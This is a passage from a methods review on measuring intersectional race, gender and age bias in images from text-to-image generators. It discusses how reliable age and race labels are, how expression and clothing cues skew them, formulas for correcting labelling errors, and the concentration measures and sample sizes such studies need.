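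The overall correlation between prompted and estimated age was at least 0.96 for every pair of generator and estimator. A high correlation is easy to reach across such a wide age range, since almost any method can tell a child from a pensioner. For FLUX, the correlation with JAM's estimates was only 0.38 among people prompted to be in their 20s and 0.20 among those in their 30s. Random errors of the size found for FLUX would limit the correlation within a decade to about 0.44, so the 0.38 is unsurprising. The 0.20 suggests that FLUX draws people of 31 and 39 very similarly, or that JAM can't tell them apart.

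Errors were larger for the oldest people in images from some generators. In Epic Realism's images, JAM's average error reached 7.7 years for people prompted to be in their 70s.

Novikov and colleagues also found that the gap between JAM's age estimates and the prompted ages differed by gender. In FLUX's images, JAM estimated men to be 2.2 years older than prompted and women 0.7 years older. In Stable Diffusion's, it estimated men to be 0.3 years younger than prompted and women 1.1 years younger. Relative to the prompted age, the estimates were about one year lower for women than for men in both generators. The generators may draw women younger, or JAM may underestimate women's ages. If the error is JAM's, it would create a small false link between women and youth that generating more images wouldn't remove.

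For trait prompts, the main evidence comes from Naik and Nushi, who compared human labels with those of FairFace's classifier. Across adjectives, the shares of faces that humans and the classifier placed in each age band correlated at 0.91 for ages 18–40 and 0.90 for 40–60. These correlations are still high, but they are the lowest that Naik and Nushi report for traits. They are also not fully independent, because when nearly everyone falls into one of two bands, a larger share in one means a smaller share in the other.

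The researchers could not compute a meaningful correlation for children or for people over 60, as with the rarer races. Their finding that "caring" and "altruistic" produced more people over 60 therefore depends only on the human labels.

Wei and colleagues tested FairFace's classifier on three collections of real photographs. It chose the right age band 73% of the time, and its mistakes mostly fell in neighbouring bands. They also generated faces from prompts with explicit age words such as "young", "middle-aged" and "old", and the classifier recognised the oldest group comparatively well. But a generator may respond to "old" with an unmistakably old face, and the 60-year-olds it produces for "a wise person" could be much harder to classify.

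### What the ContextBias figures measure

*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026), a study of occupations, uses the vision-language model GPT-5-mini to label images. To check the labels, the researchers put common attributes into prompts such as "a photo of an adult waitress", made ten images per prompt, and counted how often GPT-5-mini reported the attribute in the prompt. Accuracy for age ranged from 65% to 100%, depending on the generator.

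| Generator | Age label matched the prompt |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 80% |
| Qwen-Image | 75% |
| FLUX.1 | 65% |

This check also mixes the generator's errors with the labeller's, so 65% doesn't mean that GPT-5-mini misjudged a third of FLUX's faces. The wording may have affected the result too. The study's age labels include "young adult", "middle-aged" and "older adult", but no plain "adult", so it is unclear what counted as a match for the waitress.

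The test also doesn't measure how often the labeller reports an attribute wrongly. It counts only how often the labeller finds an attribute that the prompt requested, so a labeller that answered "young adult" for every face would score 100% on prompts for young adults.

The prompts probably covered few or no older people, because the researchers chose attributes that were already common in their images. Age scored 0.978 on their measure of concentration, where 1 means that everyone has the same label. That score corresponds to about 99% of people sharing one age label.

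The age scores may also be based on few images. All four are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 images per generator. With so few images, the gap between 65% and 80% could easily be due to chance, though the gap between 65% and 100% would be harder to explain that way.

Kolli and colleagues also compared GPT-5-mini with three human annotators and found a kappa of 0.82. That figure covers all the attributes compared, including clothing and scenery, so it doesn't show how well the model judges age.

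### Smooth skin, grey hair and retouching

Wrinkles, skin texture and grey hair usually appear together on real faces, but a generator can combine them in unusual ways. If a generated woman has white hair and the skin of a 40-year-old, one labeller may go by the hair and guess 65, while another goes by the skin and guesses 45. A retouched style, as in fashion portraits, removes the fine lines that would help them decide.

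Novikov and colleagues found that images whose estimated age was more than 11 years from the prompted age typically had stylised or ambiguous features, which suggests that style affects age estimates. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* describes portraits of elderly people with exaggerated wrinkles and harsh lighting, which could also make a face look older than it otherwise would.

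Make-up also makes women's ages harder to judge. In *Your ID, please?*, more observers overestimated the women's ages when the women wore make-up, a mask or both. On an older face, make-up may instead make a woman look younger by hiding lines. Novikov and colleagues mention cosmetics as a possible reason estimators are less accurate for women. A smile can also change how old a person looks.

Details other than the face can also mislead labellers. De Ninno, Melis and Belotti, in *Designed to exclude?*, asked ChatGPT-4o for pictures of everyday activities and then questioned it about some of them. It described a man who looked to be in his 30s or 40s as 58, explaining that people who want to simplify daily tasks often use voice assistants like the one in the picture. In a trait study, a labeller that knew the prompt was "a wise person" might give a higher age in the same way, so researchers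 should hide the prompt from labellers.

### Older women

De Ninno and colleagues studied visual ageism, which means showing too few older people or portraying them in a prejudiced way. Their 108 images contained 156 people.

| | Young | Older men | Older women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone or in groups | 140 | 14 | 2 |

No picture had an older woman as its only subject. The researchers interpret this as double discrimination, but the numbers alone don't show that age and gender interact. Only 30 of the 156 people were women and only 16 were older. If age and gender were unrelated, one would expect about three older women, and there were two. The images also show the problem with age labels, because most of the "older" men looked to be in their 40s or 50s and would fall into Naik and Nushi's 40–60 band.

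The neutral faces that Wei and colleagues generated are stronger evidence. Their 24 combinations of race, gender and age include eight for people over 60, one for each gender in four racial groups. The eight rarest combinations each averaged less than 0.1% of faces across the generators. Seven of these are for people over 60 and five are female. Three are Black, two Asian, two "other" and one white.

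Only one set of combinations fits those totals. The eight rarest groups must be all four groups of older women, older Black, Asian and "other" men, and one group of Black women under 60. Older white men are the only older group not among them. Older women of all races together average less than 0.4% of faces.

Such small numbers make age errors much more damaging. Suppose viewers would see 150 middle-aged women and 10 older women in 1,000 images for some adjective. If a labeller classes 6% of the middle-aged women as older and 30% of the older women as middle-aged, it reports 16 older women, nine of them wrongly. If its only error is instead to place seven of the ten older women under 60 because their skin looks retouched, it reports three, and the adjective seems to exclude older women almost completely. Errors of a few faces would hardly change the share of young women.

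Checking the older women by hand takes little work because there are so few of them. Several people could estimate the age of every woman whom the software places above 50, which would catch most mistakes around the boundary at 60 without relabelling the whole set.

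## How labelling errors and trait cues distort the result

An image belongs in a cell such as "white man over 60" only if the labeller gets race, gender and age right together, so errors that look tolerable for each attribute add up. Suppose a labeller is right about gender for 99% of images, about race for 75% and about age for 60%. If the errors are independent, all three labels are right for

0.99 × 0.75 × 0.60 ≈ 0.45

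or about 45% of the images.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. A blurred or heavily stylised face is hard to label for both race and age, so mistakes tend to fall on the same images. The three accuracy figures alone tell us only that the share of images with three correct labels is between 34%, if the errors overlap as little as possible, and 60%, if they overlap as much as possible.

Error rates also differ across combinations of race, gender and age. Age estimators make more errors on women's faces and on older faces, and FairFace's classifier agrees less often with its own dataset's labels for non-white people. An overall age accuracy of 60% could therefore mean 75% for young white men and 30% for older Black women.

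Labelling errors change a cell's count only when the number of images wrongly moved out of it differs from the number wrongly moved in. If a labeller wrongly moves ten white men from the oldest age band to the middle one, and ten others from the middle band to the oldest, both totals stay correct.

### Correcting the share in one cell

Researchers can estimate this balance if they have reference labels for some of the images, such as the answers of several people who looked at each face. The correction uses four numbers:

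- q, the share of images that the labeller puts in the cell
- p, the share that would be in the cell under the reference labels
- s, the share of the cell's members that the labeller recognises
- c, the share of all other images that the labeller correctly keeps out

The observed share consists of recognised members plus outsiders let in by mistake:

q = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)

Solving for p gives

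p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose the labeller puts 10% of images in the cell, correctly including 60% of the images that belong there and correctly excluding 98% of the rest. Then the corrected share is p = 0.08 / 0.58, or about 0.14, so the raw share of 10% is more than a quarter too low.

The result depends heavily on c, because most images lie outside any one cell. If the labeller correctly excluded 96% of the images outside the cell instead of 98%, the corrected share would be 11%. At 90%, wrongly included images would account for the whole observed 10%, and the corrected share would be zero.

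The formula can give impossible results for rare groups. If the labeller reports 1% of images in the cell and c is 0.98, the corrected share is about −2%. Chance or a slightly wrong value of c could produce this. Older women of all races together made up less than 0.4% of the neutral images that Wei and colleagues generated, so correcting their share would require a value of c accurate to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

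### Tests of the correction

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) tested this correction against human labels in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*. Crowd workers labelled about 9,000 faces from each of two older face generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion.

Workers labelled 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 images as women. A classifier with an average accuracy of 97% put the share at 61.0%, because it recognised men more reliably than women. The correction raised this estimate to 63.8%, which cut the error from 4.98% to 0.62% of the true share.

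Age was harder to classify. To control the true share of each age class, the researchers drew real celebrity photographs in fixed proportions and had a classifier sort them into two classes. It correctly labelled 75% of one class and 85% of the other. When 90% of the photographs came from the first class, the classifier put 69% in that class, and the correction raised the estimate to 90.5%. Across five such mixtures, the correction reduced the average error from 17.63% to 0.68%. It worked almost as well for a label of attractiveness.

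These results show that the arithmetic works when s and c are known. The researchers measured both rates on real photographs and found nearly the same rates on generated faces. But StyleGAN2 and the classifier were trained on the same collection of celebrity portraits, so a close match was likely. In Stable Diffusion, the researchers tested only gender, using neutral wordings such as "a person" and "an individual", and the error rates varied by no more than about a percentage point between them. That is reassuring for neutral prompts, but adding an adjective can change a picture much more than replacing "person" with "individual" does.

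### The full table of errors

The single-cell formula uses the same c for everyone outside the cell, but a labeller is far more likely to mistake a white man of 55 for one over 60 than to mistake a young Black woman for one. The value of c therefore depends on who else is in the images. If an adjective produces more middle-aged white men, the labeller will wrongly count more of them as over 60, even if the labeller is no more likely to misjudge any given face.

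A full table of errors solves this problem by listing how often each group receives each label. Here is an invented table for age:

| Label given | Under 40 in the reference | 40–60 in the reference | Over 60 in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 90% | 20% | 0% |
| 40–60 | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| Over 60 | 0% | 10% | 70% |

If M is this table, each observed share is a weighted sum of the reference shares:

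qᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ pⱼ

A labeller can report the right age shares for the neutral prompt and still get a trait prompt's shares wrong. Suppose the neutral prompt's images are 60% under 40, 30% from 40 to 60, and 10% over 60. This labeller mislabels 18% of the faces, but the errors cancel, so it reports exactly those shares. Now suppose a trait prompt's true shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The same labeller reports 33%, 36% and 31%, understating the oldest group by nine percentage points. Solving the three equations together recovers the true shares for both prompts.

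Teo and colleagues give the same equations for three labels but tested the method only on attributes with two, because they lacked labelled data. The number of error rates to estimate grows quickly with the number of labels. Naik and Nushi's 56 combinations of race, gender and age would require 3,080. Assuming that race, gender and age errors are independent would reduce this to 56, but that assumption is doubtful. And if a generator draws almost no older Black women, there are hardly any images from which to estimate how often a labeller mislabels them.

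### How an adjective can change the error rates

If s and c are the same for a trait prompt and the neutral prompt, labelling errors can only make the difference between them look smaller:

q(trait) − q(neutral) = (s + c − 1) × [p(trait) − p(neutral)]

With s = 0.60 and c = 0.98, a real difference of ten percentage points appears as about six. As long as s and c add up to more than 1, such errors can't create a difference or reverse one.

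The adjective in a trait prompt may change labelling error rates. A cheerful person probably smiles, an ambitious one may wear a suit, and a threatening one may scowl in dim light. If such cues alter how a labeller judges race or age, the same mix of faces will produce different counts.

In the running example, p is 0.14 and the labeller reports 10%. Suppose a trait leaves p unchanged but lowers s from 0.60 to 0.45:

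q = 0.14 × 0.45 + 0.86 × 0.02 ≈ 0.08

The observed share falls from 10% to 8%, so the adjective appears to make the group a fifth rarer. Correcting both figures with the neutral prompt's error rates doesn't help, because the corrected figures, 14% and 10%, show a larger drop.

A three-point drop in c shifts the observed share more than the 15-point change in s does. If c fell from 0.98 to 0.95 and s stayed at 0.60, the share would rise to almost 13%.

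### Anger, clothing and perceived race

Psychologists have measured how a cue affects racial labelling by changing the cue while keeping the face the same. In *Ambiguity in Social Categorization* (2004), Hugenberg and Bodenhausen showed white American students 15 computer-generated male faces designed to be racially ambiguous. Each face appeared once looking happy and once looking angry, and the students quickly sorted them as Caucasian or African American. Twenty students took part in the first study and 57 in the second.

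The students also took a timed word-sorting test of implicit prejudice. In both studies combined, those with higher scores tended to class more of the angry faces as African American, with a correlation of 0.21. For happy faces, the correlation was 0.07 and not significant. How warmly the students said they felt towards each group made no reliable difference.

These results often don't fit the simple claim that anger makes a face look Black. In the first study, expression alone had no significant effect, and the link with prejudice was weak. In a trait study, the labels for a word such as "threatening" may therefore depend partly on who does the labelling. *Incidental Cues to Threat and Racial Categorization* (Thorstenson, Pazda and colleagues, 2019) cites several studies in which viewers tended to place angry or threatening faces in a group other than their own. A panel of white labellers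 and a panel of Black labellers could then err in opposite directions.

A tendency to see threatening people as Black would have pushed the labels in the study by Fraser and colleagues towards darker skin. This bias is therefore unlikely to explain one of their surprising results, that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion produced lighter-skinned people for "threatening".

Clothing can also affect perceived race. Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011), in *Looking the Part*, created 16 computer-generated faces and varied each in 13 steps from typically white to typically Black. They showed the faces with business clothes or a janitor's uniform and asked 34 students to classify each as white or Black. The uniform raised the odds of a "Black" answer by about 20%, and by about 30% in a second experiment with 21 students.

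Those figures amount to a shift of roughly four to seven percentage points for a face that would otherwise split viewers evenly. The effect was stronger for ambiguous faces than for clear ones. If a fifth of a generator's faces were that ambiguous and the rest were clear, swapping uniforms for suits would raise the overall share of faces labelled white by about one point. Such clothing could therefore create a small racial difference between images for "ambitious" and "lazy", but not a large one.

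The second experiment also tracked how the students moved the mouse towards an answer. When they classified a face in a janitor's uniform as white, or one in business clothes as Black, the mouse's path bent slightly towards the other answer. This suggests that clothing influenced their judgement even when it didn't change the label they chose.

The experiment offered only two answers. With seven racial categories, some of which viewers often confuse, more faces would be ambiguous and clothing might influence the answers more. A generator may change hair, lighting and background as well as clothes, and the combined effect could be larger than that of a uniform alone.

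### Smiling and perceived age

In a conference abstract, *The effect of emotional expression on perceived facial age* (2015), Ganel reported that viewers consistently judged smiling faces older than neutral faces of the same people. He attributed this to wrinkles that form around the eyes, and found a similar effect for expressions other than smiles. In *Smiling makes you look older* (2015), he also challenged the common belief that a smile makes a face look younger.

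Ganel and Goodale asked 40 people to estimate the ages of 35 women and 35 men. Each participant saw a given person either smiling or with a neutral expression, so nobody could compare the two. According to The Psychologist, smiling added about a year to the estimates on average.

Whether smiling makes people look older depends on their age and gender. In *The effect of smiling on the perceived age*, Ganel and Goodale (2021) showed 30 students photographs of 240 people. Smiling made both women and men aged 20 to 39 look older, but among people aged 40 to 59 it made only men look older. It made no significant difference for people aged 60 to 79, probably because a few extra wrinkles matter less on a face that already has many.

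Not all the evidence agrees. *Age of smile*, a replication study, cites two earlier experiments in which people associated smiling with youth. In one, participants only had to sort faces into "young" and "old", so a general belief about smiling could easily have influenced their answers.

A shift of one or two years matters mainly near the boundary between two age bands. In the earlier example of a face that looks 38, adding a year and a half would raise the chance of a label over 40 from 34% to 46%. But such a shift would move very few young adults into the over-60 band, so it can't explain much of Naik and Nushi's finding that "caring" and "altruistic" produced more people over 60.

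### The same cues in software

Smiles affect some programs' age estimates far more than they affect people's. *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated*, a 2022 study by Ganel, Sofer and Goodale, tested 21 programs on the same photographs. The programs' average error for young women rose from 4.6 years with a neutral expression to 6.9 with a smile, while human viewers' error rose only from 4.5 to 5.0.

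The effect of smiling on age estimates differed widely between programs. Face++ estimated the young women's average age at 30.3 when they had neutral expressions and 41.1 when they smiled, although their true average was about 25. Two other programs gave young women slightly lower ages when they smiled. In a study with a boundary at 40, smiling would have moved the average young woman into the middle band if Face++ had estimated the ages.

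For people over 60, most programs erred in the other direction. VeriLook's average estimate for the older women fell from 61.5 to 58.7 when they smiled, below the boundary of 60. An adjective that makes everyone smile could therefore reduce the number of people labelled as older without changing who appears. This is the kind of fall in s described in the running example.

Vision-language models can also respond to cues outside the face. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) gave an image generator prompts such as "a person feeling happy", had a second model describe the resulting image, and used the description as the next prompt. Over repeated rounds, the people in the images shifted towards younger ages and, for emotion prompts, also towards women.

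The researchers mapped which parts of each picture influenced the describing model's output. Some of its predictions about emotions and activities relied on hair or background instead of the face or body. The maps didn't concern labels for race or age, but they are a reason to check whether a model used as a labeller relies on similar cues.

A classifier's usual accuracy test doesn't measure whether its error rate changes with the trait in the prompt. AlDahoul and colleagues, for example, used their race classifier to label 10,000 images for each of eight descriptions, including "intelligent", "poor" and "terrorist". The word "terrorist" probably changes beards, clothes and backgrounds as well as faces, so the classifier's error rates for ordinary portraits may not apply to those images.

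### Controls and their limits

The right controls depend on the research question. If researchers want to know whom viewers see in the pictures, a suit's influence on those viewers is part of the answer, and controlling for it would give the wrong result. If they want to know whether the generator drew different faces, that influence is a distortion. An error that only software makes, such as the jump of almost 11 years in Face++'s age estimates, is a problem for both questions.

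The simplest control is to hide the prompt from the labellers and mix the images from all prompts in random order. Labellers can still see cues such as a scowl or a suit, and telling them to ignore these may not work. The review *Dress is a Fundamental Component of Person Perception* describes experiments in which viewers rated people in richer-looking clothes as more competent even when told to disregard clothing. Those experiments measured perceived competence, so the effect of such instructions on race labels could differ.

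Cropping an image to the face removes most of the clothing and setting. If 80% of the full images for "ambitious" receive the label "white" but only 76% of the cropped ones do, the parts outside the crop probably account for some of the association. But the crop may also remove features that help in judging age, such as the neck and hairline.

Cropping can't remove the expression, and a very tight crop can strengthen its effect. When Ganel and Goodale showed only the eye region, smiling added more to perceived age than it did with the whole face visible. Hiding the mouth doesn't remove the effect either, because *Smiling makes you look older, even when you wear a mask* found it for people in face masks.

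Researchers can isolate the effect of expression by editing a neutral-prompt face to smile or scowl and comparing the labels for both versions. Hugenberg and Bodenhausen used modelling software that changed the expression without altering the face's structure. Modern image editors produce more realistic pictures but may change more than the expression. An editor that has learned to associate smiles with young women might smooth the skin or soften the jaw while adding a smile, and the comparison would then mix the effect of the smile with the effect of those other changes.

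Using pictures of real people, each photographed with two expressions, avoids this problem. These pictures show how much a smile changes a labeller's labels, but not how often or how broadly people smile in images generated from a "caring" prompt.

The most direct control is to check the software's errors separately for each trait by having several people label a random sample of that trait's images. For age, *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* measures how far individual estimates scatter around a face's average perceived age, which requires no date of birth. Researchers can also subtract that average from the software's estimate for each face. If the typical difference is +1 year for the neutral prompt and +6 years for "cheerful", the adjective has changed the software's error.

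Such checks require many images. In 100 images for a trait, a cell with a 14% share has only about 14 faces, so an estimate of s for that cell has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points, too wide to distinguish 0.60 from 0.45. Reducing the margin to seven points would take roughly 1,300 images per adjective.

A cheaper method avoids estimating s and c. People check every image that the software put in the cell and a random sample of those it left out, then add the confirmed members to the estimated number of missed ones. Suppose the software puts 80 of 1,000 images in the cell. If people confirm 62 of them and find 16 missed members in a random sample of 200 from the other 920, the estimate is

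(62 + 920 × 16/200) / 1,000 ≈ 0.14

This estimates the true share from 280 checked images, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. But people labelling 280 randomly chosen images by hand would get nearly the same precision. Labelling software that misses more than half of a group therefore saves little work when the aim is to count that group.

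## Measuring concentration across race, gender and age together

Once every image has a race, gender and age label, researchers can count the images for each combination of the three. They then have to determine how concentrated those counts are, and how much of the concentration comes from the adjective in the prompt rather than from the generator's general tendencies or chance.

An invented example can illustrate every measure in use. A generator makes 200 images for "a reliable person" and 200 for the neutral prompt. Labellers sort the images into two genders, two racial groups and two age bands, which gives eight cells.

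| Cell | "Reliable": images | "Reliable": share | Neutral: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men, 40 and over | 120 | 60% | 50% |
| White men under 40 | 20 | 10% | 12% |
| White women under 40 | 20 | 10% | 12% |
| White women, 40 and over | 10 | 5% | 6% |
| Non-white men, 40 and over | 10 | 5% | 6% |
| Non-white men under 40 | 10 | 5% | 6% |
| Non-white women, 40 and over | 5 | 2.5% | 4% |
| Non-white women under 40 | 5 | 2.5% | 4% |

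### Largest cell, occupied cells and effective number

The share of images in the largest cell, 60% for "reliable", is the easiest figure to explain, but it doesn't show how the other 40% are spread. The number of occupied cells doesn't show how full each one is. It is eight for both prompts, because a cell with five images counts as much as one with 120. Wei and colleagues avoided this by treating any cell with less than 1% of the images as nearly empty. That rule suits their 1,000 images per prompt, but in a set of 50, one image is 2% of the total, so no occupied cell could fall below the threshold.

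Entropy uses all the shares at once. If pᵢ is the share of images in cell i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when all images fall in the same cell and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of cells, when all cells are equally full. For "reliable", the entropy is 1.40 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) out of a possible 2.08.

Entropy in nats is hard for most readers to interpret, so it helps to convert it into an effective number of groups, exp(H). For "reliable" this is about 4.1, so the images are as varied as if they were split equally among about four groups. For the neutral prompt it is about 5.0. Ecologists use the same quantity, a Hill number, to count species. *GeoDiv* (2026), a framework for measuring geographical variety in generated pictures, applies it to image generators and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, so that questions with different numbers of possible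 answers can be compared.

### Distance from a reference distribution

Entropy doesn't depend on which groups are common. If an adjective swapped the shares of older white men and young white women, half of the images would show young white women and the entropy would stay the same. To detect a change like that, researchers compare the cells one by one with a reference distribution. Total variation distance adds up the differences:

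D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − rᵢ|

where rᵢ is the reference share of cell i. D runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of images that would have to move to another cell to match the reference. Measured from equal shares of 12.5% per cell, the distance for "reliable" is 0.475. Measured from the neutral prompt, it is only 0.10.

Distance also has a limitation, because it doesn't show the direction of a change. Two more invented examples, alongside "reliable", illustrate this. "Patient" lowers the share of older white men to 40% and spreads the difference over the other cells, while "lively" swaps the shares of older white men and young white women.

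| Prompt | Largest cell | Effective number | Distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 5.0 | 0 |
| "Reliable" | 60% | 4.1 | 0.10 |
| "Patient" | 40% | 6.0 | 0.10 |
| "Lively" | 50% | 5.0 | 0.38 |

The images for "reliable" and "patient" differ equally from those for the neutral prompt, but only "reliable" narrows the range of people shown. "Lively" changes who appears far more than either, without narrowing the range. Evidence that a trait concentrates images in fewer combinations of race, gender and age must therefore include a drop in the effective number as well as a distance from the neutral prompt.

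Wei and colleagues also report Kullback–Leibler divergence, which weights each cell by the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. It becomes infinite if a trait prompt produces even one image in a cell that is empty for the neutral prompt. This will happen often with many cells and few images, so they report it alongside total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stay finite.

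Other common measures are closely related to total variation, but their values can mislead when attributes have different numbers of categories. Wu and colleagues use the average absolute difference from equal shares across N categories, which equals 2D/N, where D is total variation. Its maximum is 0.5 for two genders but only 0.278 for six races. Across ten descriptions of people, Stable Diffusion XL averaged 0.411 for gender and 0.154 for race, which makes gender look much more skewed. Converted to total variation, the averages are 0.41 for gender and 0.46 for race, so race is slightly further from equal shares. Checking values against the maximum also helps catch mistakes, such as the race value of 0.500 for "seductive person" in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is impossible with six categories.

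The deviation ratio looks only at the category furthest from an equal share. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Nag and colleagues (2025), in *RespoDiff*, a method for making generated people more balanced, define it as

Δ = maxᵢ |pᵢ − 1/K| / (1 − 1/K)

where K is the number of categories. It is 0 for a perfect balance and 1 when everyone belongs to one category. Applied to the eight cells for "reliable", it gives 0.54. The ratio reacts strongly to one dominant group and hardly at all to a missing one. An empty cell contributes only 1/(K − 1), or 0.14 with eight cells and 0.02 with 56.

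Researchers seldom apply the ratio to combinations. *RespoDiff*'s table on intersectional bias gives separate ratios for gender and race. For occupation prompts, the method lowered the gender ratio from 0.68 to 0.20 and the race ratio from 0.56 to 0.14. Even if both ratios were zero, some combinations of race and gender could be missing from the images, because the separate distributions don't determine the joint one.

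### Entropy within one picture

Some recent papers use "intersectional entropy" differently, to measure the mix of people within a single picture. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) sort the people in group scenes into eight combinations of race and gender. They calculate the entropy of each picture, divide it by the highest value possible for that number of people, and average the results over all pictures.

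A generator that always drew one white man beside one Black woman would get the top score of 1 on this measure, even though it never showed the other six groups. Entropy across all its pictures would be a third of the maximum. The formula divides zero by zero for a portrait of one person, so it can't be used for trait portraits.

The two kinds of balance can move in opposite directions. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön tested a correction that pushes everyone in a scene towards the same randomly chosen group. In the generator FLUX, it cut the deviation ratio for race from 0.75 to 0.08, so the overall mix became much more even. But entropy within pictures fell from 0.52 to 0.29, because the people in each scene became more alike.

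Pooling pictures from different prompts can also hide concentration. If one adjective produced only men and another only women, their combined images would look balanced. Averaging across generators hid large differences in Wei and colleagues' comparison of four Western and four Chinese generators. The average joint distributions of the two groups differed by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.06, while pairs of generators within each group differed by 0.37 to 0.39 on average. Researchers should therefore calculate concentration separately for each adjective and each generator, then average the results if they need a single figure.

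### Equal shares, a population or the neutral prompt

In the invented example, the choice of reference changes the result more than the choice of adjective does. The population row below uses Wei and colleagues' estimate that about 11% of the world's people are white.

| Reference | Distance of the neutral prompt | Distance of "reliable" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.375 | 0.475 |
| World population | 0.69 | 0.74 |
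| Neutral prompt | 0 | 0.10 |

Most of the 0.475 distance, and most of the 0.74, is already there when the prompt mentions no trait. A study that reported either distance without this baseline would seem to have found a stronger stereotype about reliable people than it had.

Equal shares need no outside data, but they depend on how researchers draw the categories. With seven race categories, East Asian and Southeast Asian people should together make up two sevenths of the images. If researchers merge the two groups, the target drops to one sixth.

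Population statistics are a good reference when the prompt describes something that statisticians count. Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, note that women made up 10% of Google's top 100 image results for "CEO" in 2015, when 28% of American CEOs were women. The results were 18 percentage points below women's share of the profession and 40 points below an equal share, and both comparisons are meaningful. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, tested three generators with prompts chosen for this kind of comparison. The prompts covered 50 places, 50 occupations and 50 surnames, and the researchers compared the racial mix of the images with public statistics for each category.

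No census records which people are reliable, so the closest substitute for a trait prompt is the whole population, on the assumption that reliable people are equally common in every group. This assumption is reasonable for most personality words, but researchers still have to choose between the population of the world, one country or the generator's users, and the data may be rough. For example, Wei and colleagues assigned most countries to a single racial group and counted all of Latin America as "other". They also found no worldwide statistics on race, gender and age combined, so they multiplied the separate shares, which treats age and gender as distributed the same way in every racial group.

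The choice of reference can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Jung and colleagues prompted both systems for "a computer programmer for the ENIAC", an early American computer whose programmers were women. Lower scores on their measure mean the images are closer to the reference. Against a reference with equal numbers of men and women, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.40 and a version modified for balance with ITI-GEN scored 0.33. When they instead used Google's top 100 image results, which mostly showed women, the original scored 0.69 and the modified version scored 0.83.

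The neutral prompt is the right reference for measuring an adjective's effect, but comparing against it can't show whether the result is acceptable. A generator that drew only older white men for every prompt would have a distance of zero for every trait. A study of traits should therefore report the distance from the neutral prompt as its main result, along with the neutral prompt's distance from equal shares or from a population's shares.

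### Testing whether race, gender and age interact

The adjective can make older white men more common by raising the shares of men, white people and older people separately, or by raising the share of people who are all three beyond what those separate shares imply.

In the "reliable" images, 80% of the people are men, 85% are white and 72.5% are 40 or over. If the three attributes were unrelated, older white men would make up 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.725, or 49% of the images. They make up 60%. To measure such departures over all the cells, researchers can subtract the joint entropy from the sum of the separate ones:

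T = H(race) + H(gender) + H(age) − H(race, gender, age)

T is zero when the attributes are unrelated. It is called mutual information for two attributes and total correlation for three or more. For "reliable", T is 0.11 nats. Multiplying T by twice the number of images gives a standard test statistic, G = 2nT, which is 44 here. If the attributes were unrelated, G would average about 4 in a table of this shape and exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time, so chance is very unlikely to explain the association.

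The neutral prompt shows almost the same pattern. Its separate shares predict 39% older white men, but the actual share is 50%, and T is 0.10. The actual share exceeds the prediction by 11 percentage points under both prompts. The adjective makes men, white people and older people each somewhat more common, and the share of older white men grows by about as much as that implies, so the link between the attributes comes from the generator's default rather than the adjective.

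A log-linear model shows which attributes are linked. It writes the logarithm of each cell's expected count as a sum of terms:

ln(count) = constant + race + gender + age + race·gender + race·age + gender·age + race·gender·age

Researchers start with the separate terms, add the pairs and then the triple, and check at each step whether the fit improves by more than chance. A pair term such as gender·age means that men and women differ in age, and the triple term means that this difference varies by race.

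The "reliable" images have such a triple effect. Among the white men, 120 are 40 or over and 20 are younger, while among the white women, 10 are 40 or over and 20 are younger, so the odds of being 40 or over are 12 times as high for the men. Among non-white people, half of the men and half of the women are 40 or over, so the odds are equal. A contrast this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, although that figure is approximate because some cells contain only five images. A reader who saw only a table of gender by age for everyone together would wrongly conclude that the age gap applied to all women. Researchers can test whether the adjective changes any of these links by fitting one model to the images from both prompts, with the prompt as a fourth variable.

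### How many images a study needs

Naik and Nushi's 50 images per adjective are very few for 56 cells. If a generator drew from all the cells equally, each would have a (55/56)⁵⁰, or 41%, chance of being empty, so about 23 cells would be empty on average. If a group's true share is p, the chance of missing it in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. For that chance to fall to 5%, the group's share must be 5.8% with 50 images, or 0.3% with 1,000.

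Small samples also bias every measure of concentration in the same direction, towards finding too much of it. These are the average results for the perfectly even generator:

| Images | Empty cells | Effective number of groups | Distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 30 | 0.41 |
| 200 | 1 or 2 | 48 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 54 | 0.09 |
| No limit | 0 | 56 | 0 |

With 50 images, a generator that is equally likely to depict every group seems to depict only 30 groups. Comparing 50 images for an adjective with 1,000 for a neutral prompt would therefore make almost any adjective seem to narrow the range of people depicted.

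The Miller–Madow correction removes part of this bias by adding (m − 1)/(2n) to the entropy, where m is the number of occupied cells and n is the number of images. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) applies it to survey answers from real people before comparing them with answers from language models. The study also repeats the comparison with other estimators, including one limited to groups of at least 100 people. In the eight-cell example, the correction raises the effective number only slightly, from 4.06 to 4.13. For the even generator with 50 images, it raises the figure from 30 to about 41, still far below 56. No simple formula can make up for the missing data when most cells hold one image or none.

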